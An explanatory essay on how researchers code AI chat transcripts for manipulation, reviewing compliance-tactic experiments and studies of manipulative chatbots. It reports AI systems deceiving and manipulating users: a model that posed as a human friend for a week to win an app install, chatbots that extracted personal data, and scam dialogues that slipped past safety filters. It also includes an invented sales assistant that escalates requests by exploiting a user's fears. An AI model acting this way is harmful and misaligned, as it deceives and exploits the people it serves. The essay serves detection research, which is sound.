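# Coding manipulation turn by turn or across a whole conversation

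## Units for coding a conversation

Coding a text means sorting pieces of it into categories by written rules, so that researchers can count them and compare sets of texts. Social scientists call this method content analysis and have long used it on newspapers, speeches and interviews. Researchers who study whether AI systems manipulate people now use it on chat transcripts. A single alarming transcript doesn't show how common a behavior is. By coding a few thousand, researchers can count how often a system appealed to guilt and under which instructions, and compare those counts with what the users went on to believe or do.

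Coding by hand is slow. GAO's *Content Analysis*, a guide from the audit agency of the US Congress, mentions 280 interviews that took about four person-weeks to code, even with software. Chat experiments are much bigger. For *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation*, a Google DeepMind study, Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues (2026) had about 2,400 people discuss a public policy with a chatbot for at least five rounds each, which produced at least 12,000 or so chatbot messages. At the interview coders' pace, one person would need very roughly 34 weeks to code the 2,400 conversations. Akbulut and colleagues instead used a judge model, which is a language model that receives a set of labels with definitions, a few worked examples and a piece of transcript, and returns the labels that fit.

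Even when a judge model does the coding, people still have to decide which piece of transcript gets a label and how much of the surrounding conversation is included in the model's input. *Large Language Models, Machine-Assisted Cultural Analytics, and the Agentic Turn* (2026) places that decision before any choice about what to delegate to a model.

### A working definition of manipulation

Manipulation here means influence that bypasses or undermines a person's reasoning. Akbulut and colleagues use a similar definition, in which a manipulator deliberately circumvents or degrades someone's capacity to reason, for instance by exploiting a bias or misrepresenting the facts. They contrast this with rational persuasion, which offers facts and sound reasons and succeeds only if the evidence survives the other person's scrutiny. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) instead defines manipulation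 as influencing someone towards some goal without their full awareness or understanding. The report leaves open how to tell harmful manipulation from legitimate influence.

Philosophers dispute all of these definitions. *Ethics of generative AI and manipulation* (2025) grants that "bypassing reason" fits a clear case such as guilt-tripping someone into a donation. But people also believe ordinary testimony without consciously weighing it, and hardly anyone would call testimony manipulative. The definition also misses a persuader who steers someone with a careful selection of true reasons, because that person is still reasoning properly. Hiddenness fails as a test too, since a guilt trip can be open. *Interpersonal Manipulation* rejects what it describes as the most influential account, which treats manipulation as trickery, meaning an attempt to make someone violate what the manipulator takes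 to be the norms of belief, desire or emotion.

The choice of definition changes what coders flag. *MentalManip* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2024), a dataset of film dialogues, defines manipulation as using language to influence or control someone's psychological state or perception for the manipulator's benefit. This definition omits reasoning and adds benefit, so a guilt appeal on behalf of a stranger might no longer count. Three annotators judged each dialogue, with a Fleiss' kappa of 0.596, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. Wang and colleagues had expected no higher agreement because they consider the judgment very subjective.

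No sentence in a transcript shows a person's reasoning being bypassed, so coders look for cues. A cue is a manipulative move that a coder can recognise inside a single message. Akbulut and colleagues used eight:

- appeals to guilt
- appeals to fear
- othering and maligning (turning the person against some out-group)
- inducing doubt in the person's environment, such as the news or the people around them
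- inducing doubt in the person's own perception
- false promises
- pressure to conform
- false urgency or scarcity

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* has a similar list of everyday tactics, including guilt trips, peer pressure and gaslighting. It also lists continual nagging, which requires more than one message.

### Turns, exchanges, sequences

The persuader is the party trying to influence the other, here usually an AI system, and the persuadee is the person it is trying to influence. A turn is one uninterrupted message by one party; many papers call it an utterance. An exchange is one message and the reply to it. A sequence is two or more turns, not always adjacent, that together make up one tactic. Examples are nagging and doing someone a small favour before making the real request, a tactic that appears in an earlier version of the Stanford Encyclopedia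 of Philosophy entry. A conversation is all the messages in one chat, from first to last.

Coders can also treat a series of conversations with the same person as one unit. This matters once a system stores information about its users between conversations. If someone confides a worry on Monday and the system uses it in a sales pitch on Friday, a coder who receives only Friday's chat cannot know where the pitch came from.

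Turns are a very practical unit because their boundaries already exist. *An Application of Large Language Models to Coding Negotiation Transcripts* (2024) compares the speaking turn with two smaller units, the sentence and the "thought unit", which is roughly a stretch of speech that carries one idea. Thought units are easier to code, but marking them out reliably takes people almost as long as the coding itself. Sentence boundaries depend on where the transcriber typed full stops, though this matters less in written chat. A long speaking turn leaves the coder unsure what to code. Chatbots often write several paragraphs at a time, so a single message may contain a sound argument, an exaggerated danger and a friendly question. Akbulut and colleagues dealt with this by allowing several cues to be coded in one message.

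Sequences of turns have no ready-made boundaries. *Agreement when Unitizing and Coding Finite Continua* (Krippendorff, 2014), a supplement to a widely used textbook on content analysis, gives the example of talk radio cut into 30-second intervals. The cuts can separate questions from their answers and leave uninterpretable segments. Units that fit the subject badly add uncertainty to the data, and the analyst may never learn how much. Letting coders mark their own units avoids arbitrary cuts, but two coders may then find the same tactic in a conversation and disagree about which turn it starts on. A study of sequences therefore has to test agreement on the boundaries as well as on the labels.

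### Sampling unit, coding unit, context unit

Content analysts separate three units that reports on AI manipulation often fail to distinguish. The sampling unit is what the researcher draws from the pool of material, which in chat studies is normally a whole conversation. The coding unit, called the recording unit in older textbooks, is the stretch of text that receives a label. The context unit is the text the coder may read before labelling the coding unit.

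*Analyzing Media Messages*, a textbook on the method, says that the context unit must be at least as large as the coding unit. It illustrates this with a study of a call-in programme on C-SPAN, the US public-affairs channel. Coders marked a caller's information as new only if nobody had mentioned it earlier in the programme. The context unit was therefore the entire programme, and two callers could make the same point in the same words and get different labels.

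According to a related rule in the same textbook, analysts can combine small units into larger ones after coding but cannot split a unit below the size at which they coded it. For example, a researcher who labels each turn can later work out which conversations contained a flagged turn, but a single label on a whole conversation doesn't show which turn led to it.

With coding and context units kept apart, the phrase "utterance-level" turns out to cover three quite different designs.

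In the simplest design, the coder reads only one turn. The labels take little effort, and the rest of the chat can't influence them, but words taken out of a discussion are easy to misread. *LLM-Assisted Automated Deductive Coding of Dialogue Data* (2025) describes an unusual solution in which the utterance remains the coding unit, but a language model rewrites each one to include the missing context. This may do no harm when coding group discussions, but it looks risky for manipulation, because tidying up a message could easily add or remove the pressure that the coder is supposed to detect.

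Another design shows the coder the turn together with everything before it, which is also what the persuadee had seen at that moment. *Empathic Conversations* (2022) tried several set-ups with human coders and got the best agreement when they labelled single turns with the full conversational history available. Even then, agreement on Krippendorff's alpha, another scale from 0 (chance) to 1 (perfect), stayed below the customary minimum of 0.667, though the paper disputes that this minimum suits every study. *Human-LLM Collaborative Inductive Coding for Conceptualizing K-12 Educator AI Use* (2026) used less history. It cut teachers' chats with AI into overlapping groups of three messages, arguing that a teacher's message loses its meaning without the reply it answers.

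In the widest design, the coder labels one turn with the whole transcript available, including later turns. A question about someone's worries reads differently once the coder knows that the persuader later used the answer in a sales pitch. This hindsight can reveal a purpose the persuadee had no chance to see, but it can also make an innocent question look sinister.

*Cortex* (2026), a resource on content-analysis software, warns that findings can vary significantly with the size of the context unit, and that attitudes generally come out more strongly in larger units. *Large Language Models, Machine-Assisted Cultural Analytics, and the Agentic Turn* cautions that a large unit full of irrelevant material can mislead both human and machine coders. Neither work measured manipulation, so neither shows how large these effects are when coding it. Still, readers cannot interpret an "utterance-level"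 rate of manipulation without knowing how much of the conversation the coder was shown.

Some of the relevant context may lie outside the chat. In the DeepMind experiments, the chatbot received its covert goal in a system prompt, the instructions that an operator gives a model before the chat begins. If the definition of manipulation depends on what the persuader was trying to do, a coder who has only the chat must guess the persuader's aim.

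### Two invented transcripts

The two transcripts below are invented and simple enough to code by eye. In each, an AI system writes eight turns and the same user replies to every one, so each conversation has sixteen messages. One AI system is a savings-app assistant with a hidden sales goal. Its system prompt tells it to get customers' money into an account that locks for three years and earns the app's owner a fee. The other is an adviser that has no such goal and states its purpose at the start.

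| Persuader's turn | Savings-app assistant | Adviser |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | "Good morning! Did you have a nice weekend?" | The same greeting, then: "I'm here to help you plan your savings. I'll ask what worries you, then suggest sums to set aside." |
| 2 | "How have you been sleeping?" | The same |
| 3 | "What's the worst worry on your mind?" | The same |
| 4 | "I'm sorry. That's a lot to carry." | The same |
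| 5 | "What would you most like to save for?" | The same |
| 6 | "Could you move 20 dollars into savings today?" | The same |
| 7 | "Could you move 500 as well?" | The same |
| 8 | "Now lock away your whole emergency fund for three years, for your family." | "Keep your whole emergency fund where you can reach it the same day." |

The user's replies to the first seven turns are the same in both conversations. The user says that the weekend was fine, that sleep has been bad, and that the worst worry is letting the family down. The user then thanks the system for its sympathy, says the goal is a cushion against losing work, and agrees to move the 20 dollars and then the 500. At the end, the savings-app user agrees to lock the fund away, while the adviser's user agrees to keep it within reach. Both systems build rapport and probe for a worry before they ask for money, then follow a small request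 with a larger one, a pattern psychologists call foot-in-the-door.

Suppose a coder gets the savings-app assistant's eight turns on separate cards, in shuffled order, along with the eight cues from Akbulut and colleagues. The greeting, the sympathy, the question about a goal, and the questions about sleep and worry, which a doctor might ask, match no cue. The requests for 20 and 500 dollars carry no threat, deadline or promised reward. Only the eighth card is ambiguous. Akbulut and colleagues' definition of a guilt appeal includes making people feel that they act badly by *not* doing something, and "for your family" can imply that a refusal would fail the family. A strict coder flags the card, while a lenient one treats it as an ordinary reason to save, so the count for the conversation is one turn or none. The adviser's count is zero under either reading. Even the strict coder can't tell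 from the cards that the user brought up their family nine messages earlier, when describing their own worst fear.

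## Tactics built from a series of requests

When the savings-app assistant asks the user to move 20 dollars and then 500, any pressure comes from the order of the requests. A user who has just moved 20 dollars may find 500 harder to refuse than if the assistant had opened with it. Psychologists have tested this tactic, called foot-in-the-door, since the 1960s. They have also tested the opposite order, called door-in-the-face, in which someone asks for a lot, gets a refusal and then asks for less. Both tactics consist entirely of ordinary requests and depend on how the other person replies between them.

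### A small request before a large one

Jonathan Freedman and Scott Fraser published the founding experiments in 1966. *The safe-driving sign study*, a post on the publisher Macmillan Learning's psychology blog, examines their paper closely and describes both designs. One experiment involved 156 women in Palo Alto, California, drawn from the telephone directory. A caller from a "California Consumers' Group" asked some of them to answer a few questions about household soaps. Three days later, a caller made a much bigger request, asking them to let five or six men into their home for two hours to count and classify their household products.

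| Earlier phone call | Agreed to the two-hour visit |
|---|---|
| Request to answer questions, which the caller then asked | 52.8% |
| Request to answer questions, which the caller never asked | 33.3% |
| Description of the group and its survey, no request | 27.8% |
| None | 22% |

In the other, more famous experiment, researchers went door to door and asked some residents to display a three-inch safe-driving sign. Two weeks later, different researchers, who didn't know what each household had heard before, asked to put up a huge, badly lettered safe-driving sign that would hide most of the front of the house. 76% of the residents who had received the small request agreed, compared with fewer than 20% of those who had received no earlier request. Other residents had first received a different small request, either to display a "Keep California Beautiful" sign or to sign a petition, and 47%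 of them agreed to the huge sign.

These percentages include people who turned down the small request. In the telephone experiment, only about two-thirds of the women agreed to answer questions, and no woman who refused later accepted the visit. The rate among women who agreed and then answered the questions must therefore have been near 80%. Comparing that figure with the control group's 22% would exaggerate the effect, because people who agree to answer a stranger's questions are probably more obliging to begin with. Freedman and Fraser avoided this problem by counting everyone they approached, but someone coding a chat can't do the same. If a user agrees to 20 dollars and then to 500, the coder can record that the assistant used the tactic but not that it worked, since the user might have agreed to 500 straight away.

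Later studies found a smaller effect on average. Dillard, Hunter and Burgoon (1984), in *Sequential-Request Persuasive Strategies*, combined the existing experiments and found a correlation of 0.17 even under the best conditions. If about half of all people comply, that means roughly 58% comply with the small request and 42% without it. They also found that the tactic works only when the request is prosocial, meaning it is made on behalf of other people or a public cause. It's unclear whether an app's request for a fee would qualify.

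Timing is a more awkward problem in applying these results to chatbots, because a chatbot normally makes both requests itself, with no delay between them. Chartrand, Pinckert and Burger (1999), in *When Manipulation Backfires*, made a large request of people who had agreed to a small one, either at once or two days later, and through either the same person or a different one. The small request increased compliance except when the same person asked again at once. In that case, people complied less often than those who had heard only the large request. The tactic also failed when Cialdini and Ascani (1976) tried to recruit blood donors with two requests in immediate succession.

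One version does seem to work under these conditions. In it, the large request continues the small one, as when an interviewer asks one question and then asks for time to ask several more. Burger reviewed the literature in 1999 and concluded that success depends heavily on who is asking, but researchers have used continued questions successfully with a single requester and no delay. A user may take the savings-app assistant's 500-dollar request as a continuation of the first, or as a second demand from someone they have just said yes to.

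Gamian-Wilk and Dolinski have repeated the household-products experiment in Poland and Ukraine. Macmillan Learning doubts that exact replications reveal much now, since hardly anyone today would let a team of men they don't know into their home because of a phone call. It suggests testing the idea with other requests.

### Why an earlier yes might matter

According to self-perception theory, people work out their attitudes partly by observing what they do. Someone who puts up a small road-safety sign concludes that they are the kind of person who supports such causes, and so agrees when asked to put up a huge one. This would explain why the effect lasted two weeks and held when a different person made the second request. Women who answered the soap questions also had more behavior to draw a conclusion from than women who only agreed to answer them, which would explain why they complied more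 often.

Snyder and Cunningham (1975), in *To comply or not comply*, tested self-perception theory with telephone surveys. They asked some people to answer 8 questions, which almost everyone agrees to, and others to answer 50, which almost everyone refuses. A different organization then asked both groups to answer 30. Those who had accepted the 8 questions agreed more often than people who received only the 30-question request, and those who had refused the 50 agreed less often. The theory predicts both results, since people also infer something about themselves from refusing. It is also consistent with another finding by Dillard and colleagues, that success depended on whether the small request came with an incentive, because people who were paid to say yes can attribute their agreement to the money.

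The main alternative explanation is that people want to be consistent, or at least to look consistent to whoever is asking. If they mainly wanted to look consistent, the tactic should work best when the same person asks again at once, but Chartrand and colleagues saw it backfire in that case. A private wish for consistency is harder to separate from self-perception. A related idea is *cognitive dissonance*, the discomfort people are supposed to feel when they act against their beliefs. Psychologists often test it by getting people to write an essay against their own opinion, but *A multilab replication of the induced compliance paradigm* (2024) questions whether that procedure yields robust evidence for dissonance. The result doesn't bear directly on foot-in-the-door, but it is a reason not to treat the consistency explanation as settled.

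Both explanations start from the persuadee's agreement, so a coder has reason to require it. Freedman and Fraser were less strict, writing that simply receiving a small request made people more likely to accept a larger one.

### When a computer does the asking

An early computer version involved no conversation. For *Fund-Raising on the Web* (2001), researchers invited 1,008 people from e-mail lists to a humanitarian organization's website. Some visitors saw a petition page before a donation page, while others went straight to the donation page. Those who saw the petition first were more likely to comply with the request for money.

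*AI-based chatbots in customer service and their effects on user compliance* (Adam, Wessel and Benlian, 2020) reports the experiment closest to a modern chat. Participants asked a bank's chatbot whether their debit card would work in the United States. After answering, the chatbot asked some of them for a rating of one to five stars, then immediately asked whether they would fill in a five-to-seven-minute questionnaire. It asked the others only about the questionnaire. For half of the participants, the chatbot also called itself Alex, made small talk and responded sympathetically.

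| Chatbot's style | Questionnaire request only | Star rating first |
|---|---|---|
| Plain | 63% agreed | 77% agreed |
| Human-like | 84% agreed | 95% agreed |

Adam and colleagues expected the small request to work better when people felt they were dealing with a person, but found no sign of this. They concluded that users were being consistent for their own sake, though an experiment with 153 people could easily miss such a difference.

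A bigger worry is that Adam and colleagues excluded 22 people who had declined to give a star rating, reasoning that an early refusal would work against the effect they wanted to measure. Only participants who received this small request could refuse it, so the exclusions removed the least obliging people from those groups alone. If the groups were about equal in size beforehand and all 22 would also have declined the questionnaire, agreement among people who received the small request falls from about 86% to about 65%, below the roughly 73% among people who didn't receive it. That is the worst case, but in Freedman and Fraser's telephone experiment, no one who refused the small request accepted the large one. The published figures therefore don't establish that foot-in-the-door works for chatbots.

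The experiment also measured only a yes or no in the chat, which ended after either answer. The chatbot, built on IBM's Watson Assistant, made its requests in an order the researchers had fixed. A language model with a sales goal could behave quite differently, for example by waiting for a clear yes before making a larger request, or by making a smaller one after a no.

### A large request before a small one

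In 1975 Robert Cialdini and colleagues asked students to spend two hours a week, for at least two years, as unpaid counsellors to young offenders. When the students refused, the same person asked whether they would instead take a group of young offenders to the zoo for two hours. *Door-in-the-Face Requests and Refusal Behaviour in Large Language Models* (Jordan, 2026) reports that 50.0% agreed, compared with 16.7% of students who were asked only about the zoo. Genschow, Westfal and colleagues repeated the experiment in *Does social psychology persist over half a century?* (2021). They asked 410 people on the University of Cologne campus the same questions and found almost the same pattern, according to their article for the Society for Personality and Social Psychology, *Do social psychology findings persist over time*.

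The usual explanation is that the persuadee takes the smaller request as a concession and feels obliged to make one in return. Jordan notes that researchers still disagree about this after five decades. Guilt, social responsibility and the contrast between the two requests each have some support as explanations. The conditions for the tactic to work are clearer. The persuadee must refuse the large request, and the smaller one must follow without delay. If somebody else makes the smaller request, the effect reverses, unless the original requester is still present. This is consistent with the telephone surveys, where refusing one organization's 50 questions made people less willing to answer another's 30. An absurd or illegitimate opening request can also backfire.

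A single conversation with a chatbot easily meets the conditions about timing and requester, so on this evidence door-in-the-face suits a chatbot better than foot-in-the-door does. But the average effect is small, and it shrinks when researchers measure what people do instead of what they agree to do. Feeley, Anker and Aloe (2012), in *The Door-in-the-Face Persuasive Message Strategy*, found a correlation of 0.126 for verbal agreement and 0.052 for behavior, the latter too small to distinguish from zero. In *50-Year review of the Door-in-the-Face message strategy* (2025), which covers more experiments, the figures are 0.14 and 0.08. Chat transcripts usually contain only verbal agreement, and a coder can't verify a user's claim to have complied.

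### What the transcript must contain

The experiments suggest minimum conditions for each label. Gradual escalation, in the table below, extends foot-in-the-door over more steps. Its three-request minimum is a convention that distinguishes the two labels. The experiments described above tested a single increase in request size, so they don't show whether the effect grows, levels off or reverses over a longer series.

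| Label | Persuader's requests | Persuadee's replies |
|---|---|---|
| Foot-in-the-door | Two, the cheaper one first | Agrees to the cheaper request, or carries it out, before the costlier one arrives |
| Gradual escalation | Three or more, each costlier than the one before | Agrees to each request before the next arrives |
| Door-in-the-face | Two, the costlier one first; the cheaper one is a reduced version of it | Refuses the costlier request before the cheaper one arrives |

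Coders need a written rule for "costlier." An increase from 20 dollars to 500 is easy to code, as is a move from a star rating to a seven-minute questionnaire. But if an assistant asks for 20 dollars and then for the name of the user's employer, coders will disagree about which request asks more of the user. The simplest rule is to compare requests only when they ask for the same kind of thing, such as money, time or personal information. Some cases are difficult even under this rule. When the savings-app assistant asks the user to lock away the emergency fund, the coder doesn't know the sum, but a three-year lock is plainly a heavier commitment than a transfer the user can reverse.

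A coder also needs a rule for whether the two requests must share a topic. In the sign experiment, a petition about California's scenery made residents readier to accept a road-safety sign, so foot-in-the-door can work across topics. But if any two requests can form a pair, coders will find the tactic in almost every long chat with an assistant. Requiring a shared topic or goal misses some real cases but avoids many false ones. Door-in-the-face already has this requirement, because a request for something unrelated is hardly a concession.

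The two requests also don't have to occur in the same chat. Freedman and Fraser waited three days between requests in one experiment and two weeks in the other. To catch an app doing the same, a coder needs the user's earlier chats too.

The persuadee's reply raises a different problem, because it makes a label for the persuader's behavior depend on what the persuadee does. Suppose an assistant asks for 20 dollars and then for 500, whatever the user says in between. It has 1,000 conversations with each of two groups of users. In the first group 80% agree to the 20 dollars, and in the second 40% do. A coder who follows the table will find foot-in-the-door in 800 conversations with the first group and 400 with the second, although the assistant sent the same requests to both. Anyone comparing those counts might conclude that the assistant manipulates the first group twice as often.

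Coders can record whether the persuader made a small request and then a larger one, and whether the persuadee agreed to the small one first. They can then count how often the assistant attempted the tactic and how often its users experienced the full sequence. This works less well when the assistant adapts to replies. If it drops the larger request after a refusal, users who refuse early will also lower the count of attempts, so a fair comparison between two assistants needs users who give similar replies.

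Door-in-the-face has no comparable fallback, because if the user accepts the large request, there is only a large request to code. Jordan mentions a published list of persuasion techniques that reduces door-in-the-face to a single message, which leaves out the refusal the tactic depends on. An assistant that writes "I could ask you for 5,000 dollars, but I'll only ask for 500" is drawing a contrast, which a coder should label differently.

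Users often reply with neither a clear yes nor a clear no. They say "maybe next month", change the subject or agree to half the request. In the telephone experiment, 52.8% of people who carried out a small request later agreed to the household visit, compared with 33.3% of those who only accepted the small request, which gives some reason to code the two groups separately. Coders who record all these replies as "agreed" will combine cases in which the tactic probably differs in strength.

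### Innocent look-alikes

A maths teacher gives a pupil an easy equation, then a harder one, then one harder still, and the pupil attempts each in turn. This meets every condition for gradual escalation. A customer who tries some software free for a month and then pays for a year meets the conditions for foot-in-the-door. No rule about the number, order or size of requests will exclude these innocent cases without also excluding real manipulation.

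These cases differ in how the early step bears on the later one. By solving the easy equation, the pupil learns something they need for the harder one. After a month with the software, the customer knows whether it is worth paying for. Both early steps give the person a reason they can weigh when deciding whether to agree to the later one. A user who moves 20 dollars into savings learns almost nothing about whether to lock up an emergency fund for three years. If the transfer makes them more willing, it does so mainly because they have already said yes, which is close to bypassing their reasoning. A coder can therefore ask what the persuadee learned from the small request that is relevant to the large one.

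The answer won't always be clear. A 500-dollar transfer might show a user that they can manage on less, which is relevant to saving more. A free trial that turns into a paid subscription unless the customer cancels may teach the customer plenty about the product and still make most of its money from people who forget to cancel. It helps to know whether the persuader announced the steps in advance, as the adviser did by promising to suggest sums to set aside. A pupil likewise expects a course to get harder. Announcing a series of requests lets people decide about the whole series, but it doesn't make every later request reasonable.

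Whether the persuader benefits is a weaker guide, since teachers get paid and software companies want the sale. The bank chatbot used foot-in-the-door to get feedback for its operator. The star rating gave users no new reason to fill in a questionnaire, but they could lose at most seven minutes. Coders should record the sequence separately from any judgment about whether it was manipulative or harmful. Otherwise a count of "foot-in-the-door" will combine survey requests with requests to lock up emergency funds.

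Ordinary bargaining resembles door-in-the-face in much the same way. A seller asks for 500 dollars, the buyer refuses, and the seller offers 400. An honest adviser might suggest saving 500 a month, hear that this is impossible, and suggest 50. In door-in-the-face, the persuader expects and wants the opening request to fail. A coder can rarely establish this from one transcript, unless the system prompt is also available and includes an instruction to open high. The way the persuader retreats gives some evidence. If a user says that 50 is all they can spare and the adviser proposes 50, the adviser is responding to a reason. If an assistant goes from 5,000 to 500 in a hundred conversations, whatever the users have said about their finances, the opening request was much more likely meant to be refused.

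## Rapport before a request and probing for weak points

Foot-in-the-door and door-in-the-face both begin with a request, so a coder can see from the first step that the persuader wants something. Two other tactics, both used by romance scammers, begin with messages that look kind or curious. In rapport building, the persuader is warm, points out things they have in common with the other person or confides something personal, and later makes a request that would be easier to refuse if it came from a stranger. In adaptive probing, the persuader asks what someone fears, wants or lacks, then fits an appeal to the answer.

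### A week of friendship before a request

In a romance-baiting scam, a scammer befriends a stranger online, often posing as a possible partner, and chats with them for weeks or months before steering them towards a fake cryptocurrency platform. For *Love, Lies, and Language Models*, Gressel, Pankajakshan and colleagues (2025) interviewed 145 insiders from such operations, many of them trafficking survivors, and then tested whether a language model could handle the friendship stage.

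The 22 participants, mostly from a university community, chatted on WhatsApp for seven days with two partners they believed were human, spending at least 15 minutes a day with each. One partner was a person with six hours of training, and the other was a program built mainly on Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Both followed a seven-day agenda drawn from scammers' playbooks. The program added typos and delays to its messages and was instructed to deny being an AI. On the seventh day, each partner tried to persuade the participant to install a harmless app. About 10 participants (46%) installed it for the program and about 4 (18%) for the human. Participants also gave the program higher scores on a trust questionnaire (p = 0.007, so chance alone would rarely produce so large a gap).

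The experiment shows that a language model can keep up a false friendship for a week, and that some people will then do as it asks. It doesn't show how much the friendship contributed, because nobody received the app request from a stranger. The comparison between the model and the human partners is also flawed, because the model recommended a productivity app and the humans a puzzle app, and some participants may have preferred one app to the other. The human partners also lacked the months of practice a real scammer has.

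More warmth doesn't necessarily create a stronger bond. *Measuring AI Systems' Ability to Influence Humans* (Gausen, 2025) summarises research at the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) in which moderately relationship-seeking AI systems produced the strongest attachment. Coders therefore can't treat the number of friendly messages as a measure of influence.

### Why warmth alone is never enough

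Commercial chatbots are friendly by default, so a label for warmth would apply to nearly every conversation. A coder also can't count warmth without a request as influence, because the persuader isn't yet steering the person towards anything. In the invented transcripts, the savings-app assistant and the honest adviser offer the user the same sympathy.

Gressel and colleagues tested how well software detects this tactic when it checks one message at a time. They generated 250 week-long scam dialogues, with 30 to 50 turns a day, that ended before anyone tried to extract money. They ran three commercial safety filters on every message and counted a dialogue as flagged if any message triggered a filter. OpenAI's filter flagged 18.8% of the dialogues, Meta's 2.0% and Google's 1.6%. The researchers inspected the flags and found that every one was a mistake. For example, one filter classified a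 message containing "I'm rooting for your awkwardness" as harassment.

OpenAI's filter thus flagged 47 scam dialogues correctly, but on the wrong evidence. Anyone who reports only the share of flagged conversations would count those as successes. The test is a little unfair because the filters look for abuse or particular offences, and Meta's caught 97.6% of a set of tax scams full of threats. The romance dialogues contained flattery, invented life stories and hints of wealth, but a coder would need some knowledge of these scams to recognise the pattern before the scammer makes any request.

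To code warmth followed by a request as manipulation, the coder needs evidence that the two are connected, because most good shop assistants are also warm before they make a request. The clearest evidence is a request that draws on the relationship, such as "You know I'd never steer you wrong" or "I thought we trusted each other." Another sign is warmth that disappears when the person refuses. Requiring an explicit connection will miss skilled persuaders, since someone who already thinks of the persuader as a friend needs no reminder. A study can record cases with an explicit connection separately from those where a request only follows friendly talk, and treat the latter as much weaker evidence.

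One of Gressel and colleagues' participants came to believe that the program was a software developer who missed his parents. A coder who knows the persuader is an AI can label this kind of self-disclosure as deception from a single turn. This deception should have a separate label from rapport before a request, because invented personal details don't always lead to a request, and a human can build rapport using only true stories.

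### Getting people to talk

For adaptive probing to work, people must disclose something useful. Zhan, Carrillo and colleagues (2025), in *Malicious LLM-Based Conversational AI Makes Users Reveal Personal Information*, tested how easily chatbots can get them to do so. They randomly assigned 502 people to one of 12 chatbots, which combined three openly available language models with four approaches:

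- The benign chatbots had no special instructions.
- The direct chatbots asked openly for personal information throughout the chat.
- The "user-benefits" chatbots first answered the user's question and then asked for information.
- The "reciprocal" chatbots did the same, but also offered empathy, told short stories about other people's similar experiences and promised confidentiality.

Participants could talk about anything. Software then counted the personal details each person disclosed, using 103 categories. Over 90% of people who used the three kinds of data-seeking chatbot disclosed something, compared with 24% of people in a separate test who got a form asking for personal data in return for a more personalised chat.

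The direct and user-benefits chatbots collected the most details, the reciprocal ones fewer and the benign ones hardly any. But many of the details the first two collected may have been false. Zhan and colleagues confirmed 40 cases of people giving fake information, 33 of them to direct or user-benefits chatbots and only 4 to reciprocal ones. People trusted the reciprocal chatbots about as much as the benign ones, and none reported feeling uncomfortable with them, though a few found the stories artificial. Zhan and colleagues call the reciprocal approach the most effective, which is true if the operator wants truthful answers and no suspicion rather than as many answers as possible.

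Irrelevant questions can reveal probing. One participant who wanted advice on changing jobs noticed that a user-benefits chatbot had asked for their name and age when it should have asked about their skills. The reciprocal chatbots asked questions that followed from what the user had just said, and participants found these about as relevant as the benign chatbots' questions. A coder who looks for irrelevant questions will therefore mainly detect clumsy probing.

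None of these chatbots had instructions to use the answers to persuade anyone. The trial covers the question and the disclosure. Those are enough for a privacy violation, but adaptive probing also includes a later appeal that uses the answers.

Sometimes the chat never shows how the persuader later uses the target's personal information. A trafficking survivor told Gressel and colleagues that workers had to learn a target's job, family background, daily schedule and investment experience within the first few conversations. The workers' team then used the answers to decide whether to continue, so a chat with a target who had no money would have been pleasant and ended without a request. A coder could detect this kind of screening only by comparing many conversations and noticing which people the persuader dropped.

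### Evidence for each label

| Label | Earlier turns | Later turn | Connection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rapport building | The persuader shows warmth, claims a similarity or confides something personal | The persuader makes a request | The request draws on the relationship |
| Adaptive probing | The persuader asks about a fear, wish or lack, and the persuadee discloses one | The persuader makes an appeal | The appeal uses what the persuadee disclosed |

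Partial sequences of adaptive probing need separate labels. If the persuadee ignores the question, the coder can record at most an attempt. If the persuadee answers but the persuader never returns to the subject, the coder records information gathering. If the persuadee volunteers a worry that the persuader later exploits, the appeal may be just as manipulative, but the persuader didn't probe for the worry.

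The hardest part is deciding whether an appeal uses a disclosure. An appeal that repeats the person's own words is easy to code, but "think of the people you love" would suit almost anyone. A practical rule is to have the coder point to the disclosure and the appeal, then say what the persuader would probably have written if the person had answered differently. With a chatbot, researchers can check this by rerunning the conversation with a different answer from the user. If a user who fears illness and a user who fears unemployment get the same appeal, the chatbot didn't tailor it to either.

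A model can also guess at a weak point without asking. In *When Are LLM Inferences Acceptable?* (2026), 18 people rated 215 inferences that a model had drawn from their own chat histories, and judged 166 of them accurate. But people may judge such descriptions generously, especially vague ones. *Can LLMs Infer Personality from Real World Conversations?* (2025) used a stricter test, comparing three models' readings of interview transcripts with scores from a standard personality questionnaire, and found poor agreement. In *What a One-Hour Interview Does Not Tell an LLM About You* (2026), one model interviewed people and another tried to predict their answers to a set of dilemmas. The paper concludes that interviews elicit people's traits but not the policies they use to make decisions. These limits are not much of an obstacle to a manipulator, because a user who says they are terrified of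 losing their job has provided something more useful than a personality score, and getting it may take only one question.

It's less clear that tailored appeals work better than ordinary ones. Argyle and colleagues (2025) compared four types of political persuasion by AI and found that all of them changed attitudes, but that tailoring the message or letting people discuss it with the AI was not much more effective than a single generic message. *Large Language Models Persuade Without Planning Theory of Mind* (2026) used a persuasion game with two versions, one that revealed the other player's state of mind to the persuader and one that hid it. The paper reports that models could persuade without planning around what the other player knew and wanted. The models included OpenAI's o1 and o3, which are now old, and newer ones may plan better. Still, a question followed by a matching appeal doesn't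 prove that the model had a plan, so the label should describe the sequence of messages and not the model's reasoning.

### What about good doctors?

A good doctor or counsellor is warm, asks what a patient is afraid of and takes the answer into account when recommending treatment. Both can meet every condition for adaptive probing, and a doctor who says "I've looked after you for years, please have the scan" also meets the conditions for rapport building. Zhan and colleagues recognise this difficulty, noting that designers of ordinary chatbots aim for the same empathy that the study's reciprocal chatbots exploited.

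One reply is that the manipulator hides their aim. The victim of a romance scam doesn't know that the friendship is a sales technique, while a patient knows roughly what a doctor is trying to do. In *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don't panic, yet*, Simon (2026) also treats deception as what separates manipulation from persuasion. Someone who doesn't know that an assistant's owner earns a fee can't take the fee into account.

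But coders often can't see a hidden aim either, and it may be benevolent. In *The Hidden Puppet Master* (2026), researchers randomly assigned 1,035 people to assistants with different hidden incentives. Some incentives served the system's owner at the user's expense, while others served the user's wellbeing. A rule based only on whether the aim is hidden would classify both as manipulation.

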